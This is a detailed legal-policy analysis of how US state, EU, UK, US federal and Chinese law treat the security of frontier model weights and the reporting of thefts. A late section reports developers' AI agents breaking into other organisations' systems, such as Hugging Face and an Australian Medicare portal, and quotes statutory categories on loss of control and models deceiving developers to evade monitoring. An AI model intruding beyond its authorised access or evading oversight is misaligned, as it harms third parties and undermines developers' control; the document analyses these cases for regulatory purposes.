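The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. A new company could raise several billion dollars and train a model of frontier size before it sells anything. As a frontier developer, it would have to publish a short report when it released the model and report any critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to write anything about protecting the weights. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small businesses, but revenue is a poor guide to whether a company's model is worth stealing. The laws also leave out data centres. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers. A developer's framework can describe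 what it requires of the data centre operator, but the operator has no duties to the state under these laws.

None of these laws sets a level of security. A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. A developer could easily violate a promise of two-person approval for every transfer of weights, but it could probably defend almost any practice under a promise of "industry-leading access controls". A developer that finds its own rules too demanding can also change them, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

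New York demands detail in an attempt to reduce vagueness, and a new office could make that demand effective. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates the office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to write rules that implement the law. The office could perhaps require each framework to name the attackers it is meant to stop. Requiring SL3 itself would be harder, because the office's power to add obligations covers reporting and publication, not security measures.

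A thorough public description of a company's defences would help an attacker. All three laws let a developer redact what it needs to for cybersecurity, trade secrets, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full text for five years and, where it safely can, describe what it removed and why. Outsiders may therefore learn least about the security part of the framework.

Illinois requires large developers to undergo an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies as the first such requirement in the US. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. An earlier draft of California's SB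 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The enacted law dropped them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's negotiators also left them out. The Illinois auditor measures a developer mainly against the developer's own plan, so a developer that promises little could pass. However, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which might expose weaknesses.

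### Biological risk before release

Besides security measures, which limit who can reach a model, these laws include risk assessments of what the model can do. The state laws define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One listed route to such an incident is expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the risk can come from a model that nobody outside the company has used.

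The definition excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than another such AI model. Developers will probably rely on this exclusion in biology, where journals publish much of the relevant science. The exclusion is narrower than it first appears, because a model that finds someone's mistake and explains how to correct it does more than repeat a published paper, and that help may not be available elsewhere in a similar form. How much of a model's ability the exclusion covers depends on the evidence, and the developer makes the first assessment.

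A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it manages the risks of internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews these assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". None of the laws defines "extensively", so a company might conclude that the word doesn't cover a few researchers using a version without safeguards, though that version may be its most dangerous. Nor does any of the laws require an assessment before or during training, so the first decision the framework must govern comes when a model already exists and the company wants to use it widely.

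Developers must give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, while New York's office must agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, and they are probably state officials' best chance to learn about a dangerous model before its release, but they cover only the assessments the developer has made. An official who receives a thin summary can ask questions, but California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to order a better assessment.

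The EU's definition has no casualty figure. The version published by the Future of Life Institute covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, including through foreseeable harm to public health or public security. A biological weapon would clearly qualify. The Code confirms this by listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four categories that signatories must always assess.

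The Code also applies earlier in development than the state laws do. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they set in advance, such as a certain amount of computing power or a new stage of training. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring a developer to stop a training run. The developer writes and applies the criteria for "acceptable", so the Code doesn't ban any particular capability. But a signatory that found alarming biological abilities halfway through training and kept going would need to justify that decision to the Commission. In California, a developer would have to justify it only if it had made a similar commitment in its own framework.

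### What a violation could cost

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

California could recover at most $1 million from the same developer for one violation. New York and Illinois could recover up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, $3 million in under 80 minutes, and the EU's maximum of $600 million in about 11 days. To match that maximum, California would have to prove 600 separate violations, and New York or Illinois would have to prove 201.

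The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so the maximum is unlikely for a single lapse. The state laws don't explain how to count violations, so a developer that ignored its own access rules for a year might have committed one violation or hundreds. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

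The state fines can do little to change what a large developer spends on security. A company that compared only a $3 million fine with the cost of defending against government-backed attackers would choose the fine. The state laws must therefore work mostly through publicity, the ban on false statements and the embarrassment of an official lawsuit. A $600 million fine could influence a budget on its own, if the company thought the Commission was likely to discover the problem.

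### Is disclosure enough?

California considered a stricter approach in SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable cybersecurity precautions before they began training a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, then convened a working group that produced the principles behind SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. An earlier version of SB 53 had passed the state senate by 37 votes to none. Part of the case for disclosure requirements is that legislatures have been willing to enact them.

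Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn developers' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. A developer could previously abandon its security policy without saying so when a competitor moved faster, but now it has to follow the policy or publicly explain why it has changed. Disclosure also suits a field where the technical answers are unsettled, because a statute that prescribed particular controls in 2025 might have locked in the wrong ones. Published frameworks let officials compare several approaches before choosing a standard.

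The objection is that all of this depends on what the developer chooses to promise. According to SB 53's findings, "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law doesn't require due care. Publicity is a poor substitute because customers can't judge whether a company's defences would stop an intelligence service, especially after redactions, and most of the people a stolen model might harm aren't customers.

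Uncertainty about the right standard is a good reason not to require SL4 or SL5, but a much weaker reason to require nothing, because RAND's experts nearly agreed on the levels up to SL3. A state could require developers to protect against ordinary criminals and disloyal employees, let each developer choose how, and rely on disclosure for any protection beyond that. The EU's Code already works roughly this way for the companies that sign it.

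The two approaches may also reinforce each other. Both the Code and SB 53 call for a written framework, as METR's comparison shows, so a developer subject to both has reason to write just one. If the version it publishes in California includes the Code's security measures, they become part of its framework. California's attorney general could then sue the developer for failing to carry them out, even though the state's legislature never required them.

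## Could general cybersecurity and infrastructure law cover training sites?

The state AI laws do not cover the company that hosts a training run, and they let the developer choose how well to protect its model. Infrastructure security law, by contrast, places binding duties on cloud companies and data centres, and inspectors can check that they comply. But legislators wrote it mainly to keep hospitals, banks and power grids running, and the theft of a model does not interrupt them.

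### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's main law of this kind is the 2022 NIS2 Directive (NIS stands for "network and information systems"). Member states had to turn it into national law by October 2024, but many were late. It applies to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, from energy and health to waste management. The list includes cloud providers and data centre operators but not model developers.

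A developer might still qualify under another NIS2 category. NIS2 defines a cloud service as on-demand remote access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, and its preamble includes software that customers use over the internet. A company that sells online access to its model may well fit this definition. Its duty would then cover every system it uses for its operations, including the cluster on which it trains its next model. A developer with nothing on sale could instead be a "research organisation", whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. This category could be useful because such a company may earn too little to come under the security provisions of the US state laws. However, a developer with millions of subscribers would say that its primary goal was to sell a service. The preamble also excludes data centres that a company runs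 only for itself, so owning one would not bring a developer under NIS2.

On paper, NIS2 protects model weights as well as continuity of service. Covered organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure their systems, and the directive's definition of security includes the confidentiality and integrity of stored data. The duty therefore covers both theft of a checkpoint and tampering with it. Deciding how much protection is proportionate is harder. Organisations must consider how likely and how severe an incident would be, including its effect on society, but the directive doesn't say which attackers they have to stop. A cloud company that doesn't know a customer's files contain a frontier model will probably plan for outages and ordinary criminals.

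Enforcement is stronger under NIS2 than under the AI Act. National authorities can inspect a large cloud or data centre provider on site without waiting for an incident, and can fine it up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They supervise research organisations more lightly, usually acting only after evidence of a failure. But NIS2 applies only to organisations that provide services or operate in the EU. A data centre in Texas doesn't fall under it merely because Europeans later use a model trained there.

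A more recent EU proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, also concentrates on essential services. It would grade cloud services for sensitive uses. On 12 November 2026, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on it suggested extending it to private organisations in NIS2's most critical sectors, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. These organisations would identify cloud workloads critical to "the continuity of essential services, public security or public order". That wording could cover a training run that matters to public security but doesn't support any essential service. But a developer outside the listed sectors wouldn't have to make the assessment.

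The Cyber Resilience Act suits training sites less well because it regulates products. Manufacturers that sell connected hardware or software in the EU have had reporting duties since September 2026, and from 11 December 2027 they must also design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities. The Act would cover a developer's phone app and possibly the servers that run the model behind it. Manufacturers must consider security during design and development, but the purpose is to protect buyers from insecure products. An unreleased model on a badly guarded server may not yet be part of any product.

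### Data centres as essential services in the UK

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators closer contact with the security agencies and more help in an emergency, but it imposes no new legal duties. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add such duties. Clause 4 would make data centres an essential service under the NIS Regulations of 2018, which already cover cloud providers.

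The Bill was still before Parliament when MPs debated it in late November 2026. It had reached the House of Lords in June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Its duties won't begin as soon as it passes, because ministers intend to bring them into effect through secondary legislation, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* (2026).

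Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the size threshold as 1 megawatt of computing equipment for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that a company runs solely for itself. An AI training chip and its share of the server draw roughly a kilowatt or more, so 10 megawatts can run at most about 10,000 chips. Frontier runs use tens or hundreds of thousands, so a developer's own training site in the UK would almost certainly qualify, whereas NIS2 would exclude it.

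It's less clear that the operator would have to protect the weights. Operators must manage risks to the systems on which their essential service relies, and British law also counts confidentiality as part of security. But a data centre's service is housing, powering, cooling and guarding computers. The door locks and cooling controls are plainly part of that service, while a customer's training servers are the equipment being housed, so the operator could argue that a leak through a stolen password is the customer's responsibility. The UK government based its case for regulation mainly on outages, noting that 62 per cent of large businesses rely on data centre services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the duty. As introduced, the Bill allows fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious failures.

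Developers could also come under the Bill as suppliers. Regulators would be able to designate companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that an energy company's use of a model could bring the model's developer within scope. These supplier duties would start only once a customer depended on the model, which is too late to cover its development.

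In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI incidents. Smith interprets it as a broad power to inspect AI companies and make them test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He adds that when an MP asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation will follow, so the clause's scope is not yet settled. Neither Smith nor Miller describes a duty to protect model weights.

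### Indirect duties in the United States

The United States has no general cybersecurity law for data centres or model developers. Developers instead face indirect pressure from the law on trade secrets, consumer protection and government contracts.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue over a stolen secret only if it took "reasonable measures" to protect it. Weights and training code could easily qualify as secrets. A company that fails to protect them breaks no law, but it risks losing its claim. The standard isn't high. In a 1970 case, photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas and took pictures that might have revealed a secret process. A federal appeals court held that DuPont didn't need to put a roof over the unfinished plant to keep its legal protection. That is fair to the victim, but it excuses owners from guarding against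 unusually ingenious spying, whereas RAND's security levels call for stronger protection against more capable attackers.

The penalties for economic espionage and trade secret theft fall on the thief. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both crimes for copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. The threat of prison may deter employees, but it does less to deter a hacker working abroad for a foreign government.

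The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers, or who deceive consumers about it. It sued the Wyndham hotel group after three break-ins exposed the payment details of more than 600,000 customers, and an appeals court confirmed in 2015 that careless security can be unfair. Unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers, however, and leaked chat logs would injure them more directly than leaked weights would. The FTC would have a better case against a developer that advertised strong protection for its weights and didn't provide it. Even then, it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. The order has to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" security programme,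 because the wording was too vague to enforce.

Government contractors have much stricter duties. A company that works with classified information on its own premises needs security clearance for the site and the staff involved, and a Defense Department agency inspects it. Contractors that hold controlled but unclassified defence information must follow NIST SP 800-171, the standard RAND attached to SL3. The department is phasing in certification to check that they do. A contractor that knowingly makes false claims about its compliance can owe triple damages.

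These rules protect only the government's information, so a developer can keep its training cluster outside them by doing its government work on a separate network. The rules could cover the weights if the government supplied sensitive training data or the contract required it. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought it reasonably likely that the government would use funding conditions to oversee AI. A developer could avoid those conditions by declining the money, although a large government customer is hard to turn down.

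### When Washington asked about weights

For about a year, the US government asked developers how they protected their weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 based this request on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used this power to survey defence-related industries. Bullock and colleagues note that its last survey of the AI sector was in 1994.

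The order applied to companies that were developing the most capable models or had shown that they intended to. They had to report how they protected training from tampering, who owned and held the model weights, how they secured those weights, and how the models performed in adversarial tests. Until the department set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Convergence Analysis gives a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

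The reporting duty applied earlier in a model's life cycle than the disclosure duties that states later enacted, but it only required developers to answer questions, so a developer that truthfully reported weak security would have complied. The Commerce Department said in January 2024 that it had begun to require reports, but it published almost nothing about them. In September 2024 it proposed a rule for regular reporting but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the executive order that created the duty on 20 January 2025.

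The revocation didn't repeal section 705. A later president could use it to ask the same questions without a new AI law. But Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, and the renewal that Biden relied on ran only until September 2025, so any survey after that would depend on a further extension. Ignoring a lawful demand under the section is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine is only $10,000. The answers could help Congress write a security duty, but the section doesn't authorise the president to impose one.

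### China's broader starting point

China's Cybersecurity Law covers training clusters without treating AI training as a separate sector, because its basic duties apply to every "network operator", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over it. Operators must protect network data from theft, leaks and tampering. They also grade their systems from one to five according to the harm an attack could cause. Systems graded three or higher need regular outside assessments, and the police supervise the scheme. The Data Security Law adds stricter duties for data that the authorities classify as important, which could include some training data and perhaps model weights.

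China's AI rules cover training data in more detail than the security of trained models. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require lawful handling of training data, and recommended national standards that took effect in November 2025 add security requirements for pre-training and fine-tuning data. In 2024 Convergence Analysis found no specific requirement in China's AI regulations to secure weights or code. The interim measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. Protection of the weights during development therefore depends mostly on the general cybersecurity law and on the grade that the training system receives.

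### Training in a rented data centre

Suppose a developer rents its training cluster from a cloud company, which owns the chips but leases space for them in another company's data centre. Somebody then steals a checkpoint. Under general security law, which company has a relevant duty depends on how the thief got in and where the site is.

| How the thief gets the checkpoint | Company best placed to stop it | Site in the EU | Site in the UK | Site in the US |
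|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks out with a storage device | Data centre operator | NIS2 duty | Duty once the Bill takes effect | Contract only |
| Breaks into the cloud company's management software | Cloud company | NIS2 duty | Duty under the existing NIS Regulations | Contract only |
| Uses a researcher's stolen password | Developer | NIS2 duty if the developer fits a listed category | Probably none | None |

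The operator and the cloud company owe their NIS duties to the state. A regulator can fine them, but the developer will usually have to rely on its contract to recover its losses. Cloud contracts typically make the provider responsible for the machines and the customer responsible for its accounts, settings and data. They also usually cap what the provider has to pay, often at about a year's fees, which may be far less than the model is worth. The UK Bill would benefit the developer directly in one way, because a data centre operator would have to alert customers who may be affected by a significant incident, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

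A cloud company that also runs the cluster day to day might count as a managed service provider in the UK. In Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, a minister explains that such providers must manage risks to the systems they rely on to provide their service. Classifying the company this way would bring more of the cluster's software under a legal duty, but wouldn't cover the developer's own accounts.

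The AI laws fill part of the last row. Article 55 of the AI Act may cover the developer if it sells the model in the EU, and a large frontier developer must follow the security plan it publishes under California's law. But a well-funded new company could train a frontier model in Texas, earn less than $500 million a year and have nothing on the EU market. Leaving aside export controls and any government contracts, no law plainly requires anyone to keep that model's weights confidential. The cloud company may not even know that it is hosting a frontier model, and the developer is free to choose the cheapest host rather than demand strong security in its contract.

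### Adding a sector or writing a separate duty

Legislators could close this gap by adding frontier training to the list of covered sectors or by creating a separate duty for developers. UK peers have proposed versions of both. One amendment would add "an AI product or service" to the digital services in the Bill, to test whether the definition already includes generative models. Another refers to a proposed clause that would give the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, powers over standards, inspection and enforcement.

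Adding a sector would make use of regulators, inspection powers and fines that already exist. In the UK, the Bill would also let ministers extend the regime to other essential activities through regulations. The EU would have to amend NIS2, and member states would have to change their national laws. The more serious problem is that the regime exists to protect services people depend on. A minister defending the Bill told Parliament, "We regulate only where we must", according to Westminster Brief. An unreleased model provides no such service, and the public wouldn't notice if its training stopped for a week. The proposed words "product or service" might exclude an unreleased model for the same reason.

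Rules written to keep services running can work against secrecy. An operator worried about outages keeps backup copies at several sites, whereas RAND advises reducing the number of copies of model weights and gathering them on a few monitored systems. A regulator could tell developers which goal comes first, but it would be adapting a law written mainly to prevent outages.

A separate duty could explicitly cover weights, checkpoints and training code, specify which attackers the developer must be able to stop, and begin when a company starts a training run above a set amount of computing power. It could also make the developer responsible for the weights wherever they are, so the developer would have to choose a host with adequate security and check the host's security. Hosts might then face two sets of rules. Mondaq reports that Microsoft has already asked for changes to the UK Bill because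 a cloud provider with its own data centres could face duplicate duties for the same operations. A new duty would also need political support. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the UK government has not committed to an AI bill or to giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law.

The separate duty is the better way to protect weights, because the largest gap is in the developer's own conduct and sector law was written to address a different harm. It doesn't need to replace sector law, though. In the EU and the UK, the regulators that already oversee cloud companies and data centres could check the rented site, while a specialist body checked the developer. The United States would have to create both kinds of oversight, or make the developer responsible for its host's security as well as its own.

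## Who must be told when model weights are stolen?

Inspectors can't respond to a theft they don't know about. Suppose a large frontier developer in California sells older models in New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It has trained a new model but not yet released it. On Monday 5 April 2027, an intruder copies the new model's weights. Nobody is hurt and no service goes down. The developer discovers the theft three weeks later, on Monday 26 April.

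Every reporting deadline starts at discovery or later, so the three lost weeks do not violate any reporting rule. A developer with poor monitoring has nothing to report until it notices a theft.

### The injury condition in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers to report any *critical safety incident*. The statutory texts from AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly contain the same four categories:

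- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

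The April theft fits none of these categories, so the developer owes no report to any of the three states. The second category requires the model itself to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack or evade its developer's control, and here a person did the copying. The theft falls outside that category even if the model is worth several billion dollars, although a catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion in lost property.

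Legislators chose this result. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 was amended to limit some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. New York's legislature first passed a broader RAISE Act, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version covered the theft of weights even if no one was injured, provided the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final version adopted California's wording, so a court would have little reason to read the injury condition loosely.

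The same condition weakens the emergency rule. All three laws give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But if the developer learns that the thieves are planning an attack with the model, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because a theft that hasn't injured anyone isn't a critical safety incident.

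If the theft does lead to an injury, the developer must file a report. California allows 15 days from discovery, and the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a marked departure from California's law. New York's reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the act sets no later date for its reporting section. In practice, a developer may never learn of the injury, because the thief runs the model on machines the developer can't see.

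Even then, the public would learn very little. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These totals won't include thefts without injuries unless somebody reports them voluntarily, so weights could have been stolen even in a year with a total of zero.

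Smaller frontier developers must also file these reports, but only companies above the $500 million revenue threshold can be fined for failing to do so. A start-up that is exempt from publishing a security plan can therefore fail to report without risking a fine.

A state might still learn of the April theft from the developer or its employees. If the developer's published framework promises to tell the authorities about stolen weights, the developer has to keep that promise. Otherwise it can stay silent, but it can't make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so publicly denying the theft would be legally risky. Employees who manage such risks are also protected from retaliation if they go to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

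### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, uses the states' four categories but drops the injury condition for stolen weights and for loss of control. The April theft would be reportable as soon as the developer reasonably believed it had happened. The developer would have 72 hours, until Thursday 29 April, to report it confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports.

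The bill also makes delay more expensive. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

Congress has not passed the bill. If it did, developers might not have to file the same report several times, because the three states can accept compliance with a federal reporting law at least as strict as their own. Developers would still have to send New York a copy.

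### The EU's two reporting systems

A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the April theft. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the exfiltration of weights among the Code's serious incidents, along with cyberattacks, deaths and severe harm to health. First reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the two-day deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and applies even when the developer only has reasonable grounds to suspect its model. Serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, must be reported within five days. The developer would have to report by 1 May to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

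The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers development before a model reaches the market, so the developer probably isn't excused because the model is unreleased. Records needed to investigate an incident may be overwritten or lost before a company notices it, a problem the state laws don't address. The Code's signatories agree to keep track of this information beforehand. Three weeks after a theft, those records could determine whether the developer can tell how the intruder got in.

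A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has a better argument for not reporting a theft. The AI Act requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but defines these by the harm they cause: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft alone doesn't obviously cause any of these, since the company still has a copy of the weights. The Act's *Recital 115* mentions model theft, but in its passage on protecting models, not the one on reporting incidents. The Code is therefore clearer about theft than the law it helps companies comply with. Even so, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, and a company could dispute whether a particular breach was serious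 enough.

NIS2 sets shorter deadlines for the companies it covers. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. A 2024 implementing regulation for cloud and data centre providers counts an incident as significant if it could lead to the loss of the provider's own trade secrets. The theft of model weights easily meets this test. If the developer's online model service makes it a cloud provider, its early warning would be due on 27 April, four days before its report under the Code.

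That regulation doesn't apply to research organisations, and a developer with nothing on sale might count as one. Such a developer would have to use the directive's general test of severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. It could plausibly argue that a theft with no visible consequences didn't qualify, although a stolen model may well be capable of causing a large financial loss.

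### Federal reporting in the United States

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Companies in critical sectors will have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours once the agency's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version.

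The proposal would cover most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so a large developer would probably be included. Reportable incidents would include a "substantial loss of confidentiality" in a company's systems. Copying a frontier model's weights should meet that description even if it caused no injury and didn't interrupt service. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and regulators generally couldn't use them to punish the company that filed them.

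Securities law has a different purpose. A company listed in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision. If it decided on the day of discovery that the April theft was material, it would have to file by Friday 30 April.

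The SEC publishes these filings, so the public learns of the theft and the thief may learn that the company has noticed it. The US attorney general can delay publication if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The test is also a poor measure of public danger, because a company as large as Alphabet might decide that losing one unreleased model wouldn't matter much to its investors, even if the model would be very useful to a hostile government. A developer with no publicly traded securities has no such duty.

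| Law | Is a report due? | Who receives it? | Deadline | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No one | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No one | None | No |
| Illinois's act | No | No one | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed as introduced | Yes | Commerce Department, plus state attorneys general who opt in | 29 April | At most through anonymised yearly totals |
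| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 1 May | Not normally |
| NIS2 | Yes, if the developer counts as a cloud provider | National authority or incident response team | 27 April, with more detail by 29 April | Only if an authority decides it should |
| CIRCIA, under the proposed rule | Probably | CISA | 29 April | Not normally |
| US securities law | Only if the company is listed and the theft is material | SEC and investors | 30 April at the earliest | Yes |

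British law currently requires cloud providers to report incidents that substantially affect their service, so they don't have to report a theft of model weights that leaves the service unaffected. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend reporting to some security breaches that don't interrupt service, and would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Those duties would fall mainly on the companies hosting the model. In China, rules that took effect in November 2025 give network operators as little as four hours to report the more serious grades of incident. The rules cover data theft if the authorities class the data as important and the theft threatens national security or social stability. The theft of a frontier model could well meet both conditions.

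### When the developer's own model is the intruder

In 2026, developers' agents reached other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests and training. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI learned that an agent had reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported the incident on 10 September. These incidents were roughly the reverse of weight theft, because the model broke in and the victim was another organisation.

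Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. Its categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or an injury, and neither case is known to have caused one or to have come near the law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. Under the remaining category, deception, OpenAI would have had to report to California if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring, and if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

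The law excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour, but a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. An agent could also leave its test environment through an ordinary software flaw without deceiving anyone. So whether the developer had to file a report depends on details that the developer is the first to see and interpret.

The wording that New York dropped would have handled these cases better. Hunton's summary of the earlier bill includes a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that attacks a real company during a test could easily meet that definition. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover such an attack too, because it makes loss of control reportable even if no one is injured. But the bill doesn't define loss of control,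 so a developer could argue that it never lost control of the agents because it could have switched them off at any moment.

The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to requiring a report because it lists cyberattacks among serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack looks serious enough to qualify, although OpenAI could dispute whether the Code covered the models involved. The Medicare case is harder to classify. Entering a government portal doesn't necessarily disrupt critical infrastructure, so the two-day deadline may not apply, and the five-day deadline depends on whether the intrusion was a serious breach. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack in July but possibly before OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion.

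The choice of deadline could determine whether a report like OpenAI's is late. Even if OpenAI learned of the Medicare case on the last day of August, it took ten days to report it. That would be too late under a 72-hour rule or the Code's five-day rule, but in time under California's 15-day rule. If it learned of the case in the first half of August, it would have missed all three deadlines, had they applied.

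General cybersecurity law has a different gap, because NIS2 and CIRCIA mainly cover incidents in the reporting company's own systems. The duty to report would therefore normally fall on the victim. If Hugging Face counted as a cloud provider in Europe, it might have had to report the July attack there. But a victim may not notice the intrusion, or may not know that a developer's agent was responsible, while the developer has logs of what its agent did. Neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer whose model breaks into another organisation's systems to warn that organisation. Such a warning may be more useful to the victim than a report to an agency.

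### Early reports, over-reporting and leaks

SB 53's findings justify incident reporting on the grounds that the government needs to monitor, assess and respond to emerging dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* adds that governments need to be alerted so they can step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe. This is a good argument for reporting a theft before anyone gets hurt, and it is hard to reconcile with a law that requires a report only after someone has been injured.

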